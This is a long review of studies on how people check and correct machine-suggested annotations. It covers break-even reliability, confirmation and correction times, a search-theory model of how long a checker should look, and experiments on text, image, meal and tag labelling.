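Checking suggestions at 50 per cent reliability still saves time under all of these assumptions, so the case for showing fairly unreliable suggestions is much firmer than the estimate of the break-even point. *The DALPHI annotation framework & how its pre-annotations can improve annotator efficiency* (2018) gives some loose support to a break-even point near 10 per cent, because text labels that were 10 per cent right gave people no significant help in that study.

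### Whether the two costs stay fixed

The table uses 0.3 of the manual time for confirming a value and 1.1 times the manual time for correcting one, whatever the classifier's reliability. The published figures can't show whether these times stay constant, because they pool all the fields into a single number for each action. The times may not be constant, since people check less reliable aids against other information more often. Suppose distrust adds a tenth of the manual time to both actions. The break-even reliability then rises from 10 to 23 per cent, although checking at 50 per cent reliability still saves about a fifth of the time. The platform could measure the effect directly by comparing how long people take to confirm right values in its more reliable and less reliable fields.

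Beck, Killamsetty and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Active Learning*, had volunteers label about 100 pictures from each of four collections, including house numbers and aerial photographs. Each picture came with a suggested label that had a 50 per cent chance of being right. Volunteers corrected a wrong label by choosing the right one from a drop-down menu or typing it. For most of them, this took 3 to 4 times as long as confirming a right label, which roughly matches the ratio of 3.6 in the document records.

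The agreement is encouraging, given how different the tasks are, but it only concerns the ratio. If low reliability slowed both actions in the same proportion, the ratio would stay at 3.6 while the saving over manual work shrank. The experiment also doesn't give a break-even point, because nobody labelled pictures without suggestions. Beck and colleagues treat fixing a label as equal to labelling from scratch. On that assumption, even very bad suggestions could never make the work slower than labelling by hand.

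In *Correction as Annotation* (2026), an annotator corrected the output of a parser, a program that marks the grammatical structure of sentences, on medieval Latin inventories from Marseille. The parser was retrained on the corrections after each of nine rounds of about 200 sentences, so its reliability changed during the work. The share of words whose grammatical link the annotator changed fell from 54 per cent in the first round to between 14 and 18 per cent in later ones. Over the nine rounds, the time per sentence fell from about 2.6 minutes to 0.5.

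The time per sentence fell fivefold while the correction rate fell less than fourfold, so fewer corrections cannot explain the whole fall, even if confirming a correct suggestion took no time. Practice is the obvious explanation, because the rounds with the best suggestions all came last. The parser also got better at parts of speech and word endings, which the correction rate leaves out. After the fourth round the correction rate levelled off, yet the time per sentence halved again, from 0.96 minutes to 0.48. The Latin project is therefore poor evidence on how reliability affects a checker's pace. It also shows why before-and-after comparisons can mislead, since an employer who improves a classifier and finds that checking has become five times faster may be crediting the classifier with speed that came from the checkers' experience.

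How long a correction takes also depends on the type of error. In *LLMs Accelerate Annotation for Medical Information Extraction* (2023), people corrected marked passages in medical texts. Removing a passage that the machine should not have marked was much faster than adding a missing one or modifying one, and those two took about equally long. Two classifiers with the same reliability can therefore create different amounts of work if one tends to mark too much and the other too little. A single figure such as 1.08 is an average over the errors one model made on one set of documents.

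### Fast confirmation or careless confirmation

Confirming may take only 0.3 of the manual time partly because people don't check carefully. Evdokimov and colleagues sorted the entries by what the annotator did, not by whether the value was right, so if someone accepted a wrong value in a second, it counted as a confirmation and helped to lower the median.

Missed errors also make the average time misleadingly low, as with the checker in the earlier example who let wrong labels through. If annotators missed a third of the errors at 70 per cent reliability, their mean time would be 0.46 of the manual time instead of 0.54.

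The researchers argue for a more favourable explanation, that confirmation time depends on how fast people can check a value by eye, which varies less from person to person than how fast they search and type. The narrow range of 0.27 to 0.34 fits this explanation, but it would also fit a team of 50 people who had all learned to skim in the same way.

In the image experiment, Beck and colleagues partly addressed the worry by discarding every picture that ended up with a wrong label. This removed all the errors people had accepted, and correcting still took 3 to 4 times as long as confirming. However, the data still include careless confirmations of right labels, which can't be told apart from careful ones. When half the suggestions are right, someone who accepted them all without looking at the pictures would still be right on half of them. To measure how carefully the document annotators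 check, the platform would have to plant some wrong values and count how many they accept.

Annotators have a reason to be lenient, because confirming a value they suspect is wrong saves about three quarters of the time it takes to enter a field by hand. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people revised fewer of the machine's labels when they had to supply the correction themselves. The paper recommends that one group judge the labels and another correct the ones flagged as wrong, so that finding an error does not create more work for the person who finds it.

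### Separating the labels from the software

A new annotation tool often introduces machine suggestions and more convenient software together, so comparing it with the old way of working can't separate their effects. *An Evaluation of Hybrid Annotation Workflows on High-Ambiguity Spatiotemporal Video Footage* (Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by using the same software throughout. Eighteen volunteers divided videos into segments and marked each segment as normal or abnormal (showing a crime, an accident or a catastrophe). Each person did five videos with machine-suggested segments on the timeline and five without, and half the volunteers started with the suggestions.

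The mean time per video was 146 seconds with suggestions and 190 without, a saving of 23 per cent. Thirteen of the 18 people were faster with suggestions, by a median of 35 per cent. The gap widened when the researchers left out the first four videos, so people seem to need some practice to get the full benefit. Several said they got suggestions so good that they only had to review and submit them.

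The saving is smaller than the document records would suggest for a good model, perhaps because people had to watch the whole video with or without suggestions. They also had to copy the suggested segments into their own workspace before using them, which takes more than the single click usually needed to confirm a label.

Quality is hard to judge because people can reasonably disagree about where an event begins. The researchers compared each person's segments with a consensus of the six people who had done the same video. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the score was 0.64 with suggestions and 0.63 without. People who had seen suggestions also agreed more with each other, scoring 0.67 compared with 0.62 for those who had not. Gutiérrez and colleagues conclude that people were checking the suggestions and not passively accepting them. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because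 three of the six people behind each consensus had seen the suggestions, and starting from the same suggestions would make their segments more alike whether or not the suggestions were right.

*Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation* (2023) found a larger saving in an experiment with a parser. Working from scratch took almost 1.7 times as long on average as correcting the parser's output. Times varied widely between annotators, from 50 to 200 minutes per task with the parser's help and from 130 to 280 without it. Differences that large make it risky to compare one group that corrects with another that works by hand.

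Neither experiment reports workload ratings. *AIANO* (Khattab, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) does, but the two tools it compares differ in more than their AI. Fifteen people answered questions by searching 60 short German documents, highlighting the relevant passages and writing an answer. They did this once in Label Studio, a widely used annotation tool, and once in the researchers' own tool, AIANO, in random order. AIANO could draft an answer from the highlighted passages, and it also had full-text search, which Label Studio lacked.

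The median NASA-TLX workload score was 22.5 with AIANO and 34.2 with Label Studio, and the median time was 6 minutes with AIANO and 10 with Label Studio. It is unclear how much of this difference came from the AI. In questionnaires, 93 per cent of people found the AI useful and 87 per cent found the search useful, but the researchers did not record how much anyone used either. People found 88 per cent of the relevant documents with AIANO and 78 per cent with Label Studio, probably because of the search, since the AI only worked on passages that people had already found. Frustration fell the most, from 50 to 10. People had complained that Label Studio was slow to open and close documents and made it hard to copy text, and better software without any AI might have fixed much of that.

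Testing a tool both with and without machine suggestions can separate the effect of the suggestions from the effect of the tool itself. *TranslationCorrect* (2025) compares workload when people corrected translations in a spreadsheet, in a purpose-built tool without suggestions, and in the same tool with suggested errors from two sources. Ratings of mental demand, physical demand and frustration differed significantly across the four set-ups. Only the comparison between the tool with suggestions and the tool without them isolates the machine's help, but the paper's main claim is that the tool with suggestions beats the spreadsheet.

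### Two ways to correct the same errors

The software can also change how hard it is to correct the same machine errors. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Toward Low-Burden Image-Based Dietary Assessment Through Human-AI Collaborative Correction* with 30 people recruited from a university community. Each person corrected records of ten photographed meals, five with each of two methods. The researchers had chosen the errors in advance, such as recording an omelette as mashed potatoes or leaving out the oil on a dish of squash.

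In the condition called manual correction, people opened the faulty record in MyFitnessPal, a commercial food-logging app, searched its database for the right foods, and edited the entries and amounts by hand. In the other condition, collaborative correction, they used an app the researchers had built, where they typed or said what was wrong, or chose from a list of likely corrections and pictures of portion sizes. A model then rewrote the record, and people checked the new version before accepting it. Because nobody in the manual condition logged a meal from scratch, the study compares two ways of correcting a machine's records and doesn't estimate what correcting saves over unaided logging.

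The median Raw TLX was 35.8 for collaborative correction and 55.0 for manual correction, a gap of 19.2 points. The median of each person's own difference between the two was smaller, at 12.5 points. The table shows the median ratings on each scale, next to those from the AIANO experiment.

| Scale | Meals, collaborative | Meals, manual | AIANO | Label Studio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 40 | 60 | 15 | 35 |
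| Physical demand | 30 | 50 | 5 | 20 |
| Temporal demand | 35 | 50 | 15 | 30 |
| Performance | 40 | 50 | 15 | 45 |
| Effort | 30 | 60 | 15 | 35 |
| Frustration | 30 | 60 | 10 | 50 |

In the meal study, all the differences were significant except the one for performance. People felt that collaborative correction was less work, but they did not clearly feel that they had done a better job. In the AIANO experiment, all the differences were significant except the one for temporal demand.

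People took a mean of 251 seconds for five meals with collaborative correction, 21 per cent less than the 318 seconds they took with manual correction. Clicks fell by about half, from 44 to 21. Time fell less than clicks, probably because people had to put the problem into words, wait for the model and read the new record. The logs do not time these steps separately.

Records made with collaborative correction were at least as accurate as those made with manual correction. The average error in a meal's energy content was 72 kilocalories, compared with 103 for manual correction, and the errors for protein, carbohydrate and fat did not differ significantly. But the two apps estimate nutrients in different ways, so the smaller energy error may not be due to how people made their corrections.

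A more serious weakness is that everyone did manual correction first, so part of the 12.5 points could come from growing familiarity with the task, although people had practised both methods beforehand. Liu and colleagues also gave people a card listing each meal's contents and preparation, so people had to judge the portions from the photograph but hardly had to look for other errors. The ratings mostly reflect the work of fixing a known error, which is only part of what a checker does.

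With that restriction, the study suggests that the method of correction can change workload considerably even when the errors stay the same. It could also change the break-even reliability. In the document records, corrections would need to be only about 7 per cent faster to take no longer than typing a value into an empty field. Unless manual entry also became faster, even a suggestion that was nearly always wrong would then add no time, so there would be no break-even reliability. A better menu might speed up corrections that much, but it would save much less time for someone checking a model that is right 95 per cent of the time, since she spends over four fifths of her time confirming suggestions.

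## A model of how long to check

The break-even figures assume that confirming a label takes a fixed time. A checker who wanted to use her time well would look longer at labels from a classifier that is often wrong, and might not look at all at labels from one that almost never is. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) works out how long she should look. The paper is about anyone who checks a machine's draft, such as an analyst reading a page of company figures, but the mathematics applies equally to a single label.

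Little of that mathematics is new, as Lijo acknowledges. It comes from the search theory that Bernard Koopman developed for the US Navy in the 1940s. A similar trade-off appears in human-factors research on factory work, where *The optimum speed of visual inspection using a random search strategy* (1992) derived the speed that best balances the cost of an inspector's time against the cost of her errors. Lijo adds an interpretation for AI and a formula for the loss from misjudging the error rate.

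### What the model assumes

Let q be the probability that a label is wrong, which is 1 minus the reliability. The worker checks the label for a time V. If it is wrong, the probability that she finds out within that time is

s(V) = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

where κ is the mean time it takes to find an error that is there. Every extra second then has the same chance of exposing an error that she has not yet noticed. If κ is 5 seconds, she catches 63 per cent of the errors in the first 5 seconds and 63 per cent of the rest in the next 5.

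An error she finds takes her R seconds to repair. An error she misses takes up c seconds later, possibly of someone else's time, and c is greater than R. She chooses V to minimize the expected total of all this time, given her belief about the error rate. We assume for now that her belief is correct.

The model has some further simplifications. An item contains at most one error that matters, which is always true of a label, and repairs always succeed. The worker never mistakes a right answer for a wrong one. She also chooses V beforehand and uses all of it, even if she spots the error at once.

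### The best checking time

The expected total is the time spent checking plus, if the label is wrong, the cost of either repairing the error or missing it:

J(V) = V + q × [s(V) × R + (1 − s(V)) × c]

Rearranging gives

J(V) = V + qc − q(c − R) × s(V)

Catching an error saves c − R and not the whole of c, because she still has to fix it.

One more second of checking costs one second. It saves q(c − R) multiplied by the chance of catching an error in that second, which is about e^(−V/κ)/κ. This saving shrinks as V grows, so she should carry on until it no longer exceeds the cost:

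[q(c − R)/κ] × e^(−V/κ) = 1

Solving for V gives the best checking time, V* = κ ln(q/q†), where q† = κ/(c − R). If q is below q†, the best checking time is zero, because even the first second of checking saves less than a second.

The simplest case ignores repair time and writes k for 1/κ. A check of V seconds then misses an error with probability e^(−kV), and

V* = ln(kqc)/k if q is above 1/(kc), and 0 otherwise.

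Suppose k is 0.2 per second and c, the time lost to a missed error, is 100 seconds. The threshold is then 1/(0.2 × 100), or 5 per cent. If 1 label in 15 is wrong, kqc is 1.33, its logarithm is 0.288, and dividing by 0.2 gives a best checking time of 1.4 seconds. If 1 in 3 is wrong, kqc is 6.67 and the best time is 9.5 seconds. A repair time of 8 seconds would raise the threshold only to 5.4 per cent and reduce the best time at 1 in 3 only to 9.1 seconds.

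| Labels wrong at the start | Best checking time | Wrong labels caught | Labels still wrong afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 s | 0% | 2% |
| 5% | 0 s | 0% | 5% |
| 1 in 15 | 1.4 s | 25% | 5% |
| 10% | 3.5 s | 50% | 5% |
| 1 in 3 | 9.5 s | 85% | 5% |
| 50% | 11.5 s | 90% | 5% |
| 90% | 14.5 s | 94% | 5% |

### Why a better classifier need not give cleaner labels

The last column is surprising. In a batch of 300 labels, the checker misses 15 errors whether the classifier made 20 (1 label in 15) or 100 (1 in 3). She stops checking once too few errors are left to justify another second, however many there were at the start. Improving the classifier from 1 error in 3 labels to 1 in 15 therefore saves her 8 seconds a label but leaves the finished batch no cleaner. The batch gets cleaner only when the classifier's error rate falls below 5 per cent, and at that point she doesn't check at all.

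The checker misses 15 per cent of the errors from the worse classifier and 75 per cent from the better one. This is the optimal policy in the model, although it would look like complacency to an observer.

Fewer labels would be left wrong only if missed errors carried a higher penalty or the checker could find errors faster. If an explanation cue doubled k to 0.4, the threshold and the share of labels left wrong would both fall to 2.5 per cent. When 1 in 3 labels is wrong, the best checking time would fall from 9.5 to 6.5 seconds. When 1 in 15 is wrong, it would rise from 1.4 to 2.5 seconds, so a useful cue can slow the checker down by making it worth her while to check for longer.

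### When the checker misjudges the error rate

Suppose she thinks the error rate is q/m, so that m above 1 means she trusts the classifier too much. As long as she still checks at all, she checks for κ ln(m) seconds less than she should, and m times as many errors get through. In total she loses

κ × (m − 1 − ln m)

Suppose the classifier has deteriorated from 1 error in 15 to 1 in 3 and nobody has told the checker. She still checks each label for 1.4 seconds instead of 9.5, which saves about 8 seconds a label but leaves 25 per cent of the labels wrong instead of 5 per cent. If each error counts as 100 seconds lost, the extra errors add 20 seconds a label, so she is 12 seconds worse off. If the classifier has instead improved from 1 error in 3 to 1 in 15 and she still checks for 9.5 seconds, she loses only 4 seconds a label. Under these assumptions, it is better to overestimate the classifier's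 error rate than to underestimate it by the same factor.

The direction of the effect doesn't depend on the exponential formula. Lijo proves that, for any relationship between checking time and detection, a worker who underestimates the error rate checks for no longer than a well-informed one and lets through at least as many errors.

### Relaxing the assumptions

The exact figures depend more on the model's assumptions. When Lijo replaced the constant chance of discovery with one that rose or fell over time, checking time no longer followed the logarithm of the error rate, and the share of errors that got through changed.

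For labels, the oddest assumption is that the worker keeps checking after she finds the error. If she stops at once, she should keep looking at a label that seems right until the probability that it is wrong has fallen to q†. The share of *confirmed* labels that are wrong is then constant, at 5 per cent in the example. A very unreliable classifier leaves her few labels to confirm, so far fewer errors get through. They make up 3.5 per cent of all labels when the classifier gets 1 in 3 wrong, and 0.5 per cent when it gets 90 per cent wrong.

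The formula also assumes that checking is useful from the first moment, though people must read some of a message before they can judge it. If the first 2 seconds revealed nothing, checking would not be worthwhile until about 11 per cent of labels were wrong, and the best checking time would then jump from zero to 5.9 seconds. A classifier just below that point would leave about 11 per cent of labels wrong because nobody would check them, while a slightly worse one would leave only 5 per cent wrong after checking.

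*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) finds similar jumps in a related model, where the worker can also ignore the AI and do the task herself. Tiny differences in her ability to spot errors can switch her between working by hand, checking the AI and accepting its output unchecked. Lijo's model leaves out working by hand, which matters most when the classifier is bad. A checker who could choose the right label herself in 10 seconds would have little reason to spend 14.5 seconds looking for the flaw in the AI's label.

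Huang and colleagues also separate the worker's losses from her employer's. In the running example, a checker who bears only a tenth of the loss from a missed error acts as if c were 10 seconds. Her threshold is then 50 per cent, so even with accurate beliefs and full attention, she checks nothing from a classifier that is wrong 1 time in 3.

### How real checkers compare

Lijo collected no new data on people, but re-analysed earlier studies of people working with AI. These studies don't clearly test the model. In one, consultants who used AI on a task it handled badly were faster and more often wrong, as the model predicts for people who trust a machine too much. But Lijo points out that well-informed people with little at stake would also have checked little. More direct evidence comes from visual search, where people look for a target among similar objects, and some of it fits the model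 well. In *Great expectations*, Cox, Kravitz and Mitroff (2021) had 84 students look for T shapes among near-identical L shapes, with no feedback on accuracy. Every display contained one or two targets. Of the students, 45 were told this and the other 39 were told there would be "0, 1, or 2".

That one sentence made people give up sooner. On displays where they missed a single faint target, the students who thought there might be none quit after 9.4 seconds on average, against 13.7 for the others. They found 70 per cent of such targets, against 83 per cent. The gap lasted through all nine blocks. Both groups' results imply a κ of about 8 seconds, which fits a constant chance of discovery, though two points are a weak test. The students were not randomly assigned, and those with lower expectations also clicked on fewer wrong objects, so they may have become more selective about what they clicked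 as well as quicker to quit.

How long people search also depends on how quickly targets turn up. In *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times*, researchers secretly inserted targets into displays at set moments. When the targets appeared early, people gave up on empty displays as much as 25 per cent sooner. The model predicts this effect for error rates well above the threshold.

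The prediction that the share of remaining errors stays constant fits the data much worse. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, 141 people found 58 per cent of targets when half the displays had one, and 40 per cent when a tenth did. They therefore missed a target in 21 per cent of all displays when targets were common and 6 per cent when they were rare. People did find a larger share of the common targets, as predicted, but they would have had to find 88 per cent of them to keep misses down to 6 per cent of displays.

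Some targets may have been too hard to see. In *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, Hulleman, Sergi and Wolfe (2026) showed 22 people the same displays twice. When a display had one clear and one faint target, people missed the same target both times in 12.8 per cent of cases, nearly twice the 6.8 per cent expected by chance. Extra checking time prevents fewer of these errors than the formula implies, and missing a plausible wrong label may be an error of this kind.

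The model also leaves out a finding from vigilance research, that people are more cautious about reporting signals when they are rare. Lijo's worker recognises every error she comes across, so she misses errors only by stopping too soon. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search and found a large shift towards the same caution. The shift was larger in experiments that told people after each display whether they were right, and employers seldom give label checkers such feedback.

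Inspection experiments also cast doubt on the smooth rise in checking time. Drury and Chi (1995), in *A test of economic models of stopping policy in visual search*, had ten students inspect circuit boards under different fault rates and costs. The students stopped after one or two complete scans. When they looked for one kind of fault, only the type of fault changed their stopping time. Whole scans can still be optimal for someone who searches a board systematically, because if the first half of a scan is worth doing, so is the second. But in *Limits to human optimization in inspection performance* (2001), ten inspectors had to judge possible faults as well as find them, and they often used simpler rules, such as always stopping after one scan.

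Real checkers may not know the error rate or be free to set their own pace. Telling them the error rate may not be enough, since Tai, Grange and Honey (2026), in *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue*, found that expectations from training could override correct instructions about how common hazards were. An employer may also set the pace. If checkers are allowed 4 seconds per label and k is 0.2, they miss 45 per cent of errors, so when 1 in 3 labels is wrong at the start, 15 per cent of all labels stay wrong.

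The model also gives every second of checking the same weight, whether the checker is bored, straining or annoyed. Shorter checks of a reliable classifier's labels may not lower NASA-TLX workload scores, because people find it demanding to watch for rare faults.

### Lijo's test on AI reviewers

Lijo tested some of the predictions on an AI reviewer, a Claude model, that checked short financial briefs. It could look up the nine lines behind the figures one at a time. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and a missed error as 10 hours, so checking all nine lines saved time on average when more than 4.5 per cent of briefs contained an error.

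The reviewer checked more as the stated error rate rose, but 96 per cent of its reviews used either no lookups or all nine. When the true error rate was 30 per cent but the reviewer was told it was 3 per cent, it made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5 per cent of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. When told the true rate, it checked every brief and caught every error.

This result supports the prediction about misplaced trust, at least for a reviewer that can see the costs. It doesn't test whether the share of remaining errors stays constant, because nine lookups caught every planted error.

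### What would refute the model

A single checking time can't refute the model, because nobody knows how bad the checker considers a missed error. If she spends 4 seconds where the example recommends 9.5, the model still fits if she considers a missed error as bad as losing 33 seconds instead of 100. To test the model, an experimenter has to either set the penalty for a missed error, for instance by fining people for each one, or compare several levels of reliability.

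The first drop in reliability, from 90 to 50 per cent of labels right, multiplies the error rate by 5. The second, from 50 to 10 per cent, multiplies it by only 1.8. If people check at all three levels, the model therefore predicts that the first drop will add 2.7 times as many seconds as the second to the time people take to confirm a label, whatever the values of k and c. If people stop as soon as they find an error, the two drops should add equal amounts of time. Confirmation times that stayed flat, or rose mainly at the second drop, would be evidence against both versions of the model.

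A more basic test is to tell some checkers that a classifier is more reliable than it is, while keeping the labels and the cost of errors the same. If those checkers then checked for longer, or missed fewer errors because they looked more carefully, changing the detection formula could not fix the model.

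## Correcting text labels that are 10, 50 or 90 per cent right

Few experiments on text labels both control the machine's reliability and ask people how demanding the work felt. Robert Greinacher and Franziska Horn did both in *The DALPHI annotation framework & how its pre-annotations can improve annotator efficiency*. They wanted to know how good the suggestions from DALPHI, a web program for labelling text, had to be to help the people using it.

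### The DALPHI experiment

Sixty-six people who had never annotated text marked the names of people and organisations in 14 German news articles in a laboratory. For each name, they selected the words and chose one of the two labels. The articles had about 6,000 words and contained 310 names, which the researchers divided about equally among four blocks. Pre-annotations appeared in every other block, so each person had help in two of the four. Two assisted blocks were too few for anyone to try all three levels of reliability, and each person seems to have worked at just one. If the groups were equal, 22 people worked at each level.

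Reliability here was the share of names already marked with both the right words and the right label. Greinacher and Horn simulated the machine, giving it the same mix of errors as a real name-finding model. About 71 per cent of that model's errors were names it had not marked. In 18 per cent it had the right label but the wrong words, in 7 per cent it had the wrong label, and in 4 per cent it had marked something that was not a name.

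After each block, people filled in a questionnaire about workload and monotony. Greinacher and Horn don't call it the NASA-TLX or list its questions, so the ratings can't be compared with NASA-TLX scores or split into mental demand and frustration. The table compares each accuracy level with the same people's work without help.

| | 10% right | 50% right | 90% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correctly marked name | No significant change | 1.7 s less, from 8.2 s | Significantly less |
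| Correct annotations | No significant change | 87.6%, up from 83.9% | Significantly more |
| Missed names | No significant change | 36% fewer | Significantly fewer |
| Workload | No significant change | No significant change | Significantly lower |
| Monotony | No significant change | No significant change | No significant change |

Greinacher and Horn measured the time per *correct* name, so the saving of 1.7 seconds, or 21 per cent, reflects fewer mistakes as well as faster work. If 83.9 and 87.6 per cent are shares of all the names, the time spent on the text fell by about 17 per cent. The standard deviation of the saving was 3.6 seconds, so if the savings were roughly normally distributed, about a third of people were slower with help than without it.

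### Why the 10 per cent system did not help

Two blocks contained about 155 names. At the 10 per cent level, about 15 of these had a correct mark, nearly 40 had a wrong one, and about 100 had none. The task was therefore very close to labelling by hand, since people had to fix the wrong marks and still read every sentence to find the unmarked names.

The 10 per cent system may still have affected people's speed. With 22 people and the same spread as at the 50 per cent level, only an average change of about 1.6 seconds or more, a fifth of the unaided time, would have been significant. The suggestions could have made people 10 per cent faster or slower without the test detecting it. We can say only that the break-even reliability was probably below 50 per cent.

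### Whether workload followed performance

Greinacher and Horn expected people to find checking less demanding than labelling by hand, and so to work faster and better. The results at 50 per cent don't fit that explanation well, because people improved without reporting a significantly lower workload. Workload fell clearly only at 90 per cent.

One reason may be that people had to read just as much. At the 50 per cent level, more than a third of the names had no mark, so people could not safely skip from one mark to the next. At 90 per cent, only about 7 per cent of names had no mark, so people must rarely have found an unmarked name. They still had to read for them, which might be why monotony never changed.

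It is also possible that workload fell slightly at 50 per cent and the questionnaire did not detect it. Each person gave only two workload ratings with help and two without. The researchers compared each level with unaided work but not with the other levels, so the evidence that labels that were 90 per cent right made the work less demanding than no help is much stronger than the evidence that they made it less demanding than labels that were 50 per cent right.

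Greinacher and Horn's experiment provides little evidence on whether very reliable labels become tiring to watch. A block took only nine or ten minutes at the unaided pace, and the declines found in vigilance research develop over longer periods. Greinacher and Horn also didn't separate the time spent confirming labels from the time spent correcting them, so their results can't test the prediction that confirmation time rises more when reliability falls from 90 to 50 per cent than when it falls from 50 to 10.

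### Names the machine leaves out

An annotator can see a wrong mark on the screen, but nothing shows her where a mark is missing, and she may take the marks she sees as a complete list. In an earlier study of name annotation by Fort and others, annotators favoured what the machine had marked and overlooked the rest, according to *Influence of Pre-annotation on POS-tagged Corpus Development* (Fort and Sagot, 2010).

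The DALPHI result suggests that pre-annotation reduced the total number of missed names but made people less likely to find the ones the machine had left unmarked. People at the 50 per cent level missed 36 per cent fewer names than they did unaided. But the machine had already marked about 63 per cent of the names, rightly or wrongly. If people never missed those, and overlooked the unmarked ones at their usual rate, misses would have fallen by 63 per cent. The smaller fall implies that they overlooked unmarked names about 1.7 times as often as when they worked without help. This estimate is rough, since people may have deleted some marks by mistake.

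A model's suggestions may influence experts too. *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021), a study of clinical text annotation, found that domain experts corrected the model's errors but took less initiative. This matters more when the model marks too little than when it marks too much.

### Earlier studies of grammatical labels

The problem of missing labels doesn't arise when every word gets one, as in part-of-speech tagging, where annotators label each word as a noun, an adjective, a past participle and so on. Ringger, Carmen and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the Costs of Machine-Assisted Corpus Annotation through a User Study*, timed people of varying skill who corrected tags over the web. The share of right tags varied, to imitate a tagger that improves as people train it. Haertel, Ringger and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the Costs of Sampling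 Methods in Active Learning for Annotation*, give the resulting formula for the time spent on a sentence:

seconds = 3.795 × words + 5.387 × words to correct + 12.57

For a 20-word sentence, the formula gives 99 seconds when 90 per cent of the tags are right, 142 seconds at 50 per cent and, if it holds at accuracies that low, 185 seconds at 10 per cent. Dropping from 90 to 10 per cent means nine times as many corrections but less than doubles the time, because people spend nearly 4 seconds on each word whether or not its tag is wrong.

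The formula is useful for estimating the average cost of a large job, but it explains only 18 per cent of the variation in time between sentences. Like the document figures, it also treats the cost of a correction as fixed, so it can't show whether distrust slows people down. And it gives no break-even point, because Haertel and colleagues assumed that correcting was cheaper than tagging from scratch and left the test for later. (Anyone who uses their paper should know that a second version of the formula has the tagger's accuracy where its error rate belongs, which makes better taggers look more expensive.)

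Fort and Sagot compared correcting a tagger's output with tagging by hand. They trained eight versions of the tagger on between 10 and about 38,000 sentences, with accuracies from 66.5 to 96.4 per cent. Two annotators then corrected the output in a plain text editor and had to remember 36 possible tags. Tagging ten sentences by hand took one annotator about 7.5 minutes and the other about 11.5. Correcting ten sentences from the best version took each of them about 2.5 minutes.

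Correction was significantly slower only with the worst tagger. The tagger with 81.6 per cent accuracy had learned from just 50 sentences, yet annotators were not significantly slower with it than with the best one. Fort and Sagot argue that reading takes the same time whatever the quality of the tags, and that correction time hardly matters once there are few enough errors. They put this threshold between 66.5 and 81.6 per cent accuracy.

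A reader could reasonably put little weight on the threshold. Ten sentences contained about 200 words, so the 81.6 per cent tagger left about 37 wrong tags and the best one about 7. Even at 2 seconds each, correcting the 30 extra errors would add a minute to a two-and-a-half-minute job. Each annotator did only two sets of ten sentences with each tagger, which is probably too few to detect such a difference. The threshold also only marks where a better tagger stops saving noticeable time, and correcting could still be faster than tagging by hand well below it.

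The two annotators gave no workload ratings, but both said they felt they concentrated more without pre-annotations. The better annotator was 98.1 per cent accurate by hand but 95.8 per cent accurate when correcting the output of the tagger that was 81.6 per cent accurate. The errors were so obvious that Fort and Sagot blame lapses in concentration. The other annotator improved from 94.1 per cent by hand to 97.1 per cent with the best tagger.

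Annotators of classical Syriac, an ancient Semitic language, face a harder task because they must work out the grammatical make-up of each word. In a preliminary analysis, *First Results in a Study Evaluating Pre-annotation and Correction Propagation* (Felt, Ringger and colleagues, 2012) found that pre-annotations improved accuracy when at least 60 per cent were right, and speed when at least 80 per cent were. The full analysis lowered the threshold for speed to 70 per cent. With pre-annotations at least that reliable, people worked 25 to 35 per cent faster and were 5 to 7 per cent more accurate.

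The 70 per cent here is the level from which the gains were statistically clear, and smaller gains may well have existed below it. It happens to match the figure for diagnostic aids, but that figure marks the point below which help does harm. The speed figure moved from 80 to 70 per cent between two analyses, which is a good reason not to treat either number as a property of the task.

### When the right label is not on the list

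A program can also suggest several labels and let the annotator choose. In *Increasing the Speed and Accuracy of Data Labeling* (2021), Desmond, Ashktorab and colleagues tested this at IBM with 54 experienced workers from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Each worker practised on 21 customer messages to a phone company, then sorted another 79 into 21 categories, such as "Network Complaints". They earned a 2-cent bonus for every correct label.

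One group chose from an alphabetical list of all 21 labels. The other two saw a model's five most probable labels, with bars showing the probabilities, and could click "View More" for the rest. The weak model was trained on 21 labelled messages and the strong one on 221.

| | No help | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 19 | 18 | 17 |
| First suggestion right | – | 44% | 59% |
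| Right label among the five | – | 86% | 94% |
| Mean time per message | 9.36 s | 8.81 s | 9.07 s |
| Workers' accuracy | 72% | 79% | 78% |
| Messages where workers opened the full list | – | 29% | 17% |
| Mean time with the full list opened | – | 14.65 s | 18.38 s |
| Mean time without opening it | – | 6.45 s | 7.21 s |

People worked only 6 per cent faster with help from the weak model and 3 per cent faster with help from the strong one. The gain in accuracy was statistically significant only with the weak model. The study did not include a workload questionnaire.

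Much of the potential saving disappeared when people opened the full list. The program ordered that list by probability too, so its order changed with every message and people couldn't learn where each label was. One worker resorted to the browser's search function. Everyone in the unaided group said it was easy to find a label in the alphabetical list, but only 49 per cent of the assisted workers said the same of the full list. More than half of the openings were unnecessary. The right label was missing from the five suggestions for only 14 per cent of messages with the weak model and 6 per cent with the strong one, but people opened the full list much more often than that.

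The strong model should have saved more time, since people using it opened the full list less often, for 17 per cent of messages. At the weak group's pace, their mean would have been 7.8 seconds. It was 9.07 seconds because they were slower both with and without the list. This may be chance, since the groups contained different people, but judging by the means alone, better suggestions made hardly any difference.

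When the first suggestion was wrong, workers accepted it 11 per cent of the time with the weak model and 26 per cent with the strong one. Desmond and colleagues suspect that workers learned to distrust the weak model because it was often very confident and wrong. Workers may also have accepted more of the strong model's errors because those errors were on harder messages, where the wrong answer looked plausible.

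*Tag Dictionaries Accelerate Manual Annotation*, by Carmen, Felt and colleagues, studied a program that used a dictionary of possible part-of-speech tags, without ranking them. The dictionary helped both native and non-native English speakers work faster and more accurately when its coverage was above 60 per cent.

### Why the break-even point moves

Let a be the time to confirm a label and b the time to correct one, both as shares of the time to label by hand. Checking takes as long as working by hand when p × a + (1 − p) × b = 1, so the break-even reliability is

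p = (b − 1)/(b − a)

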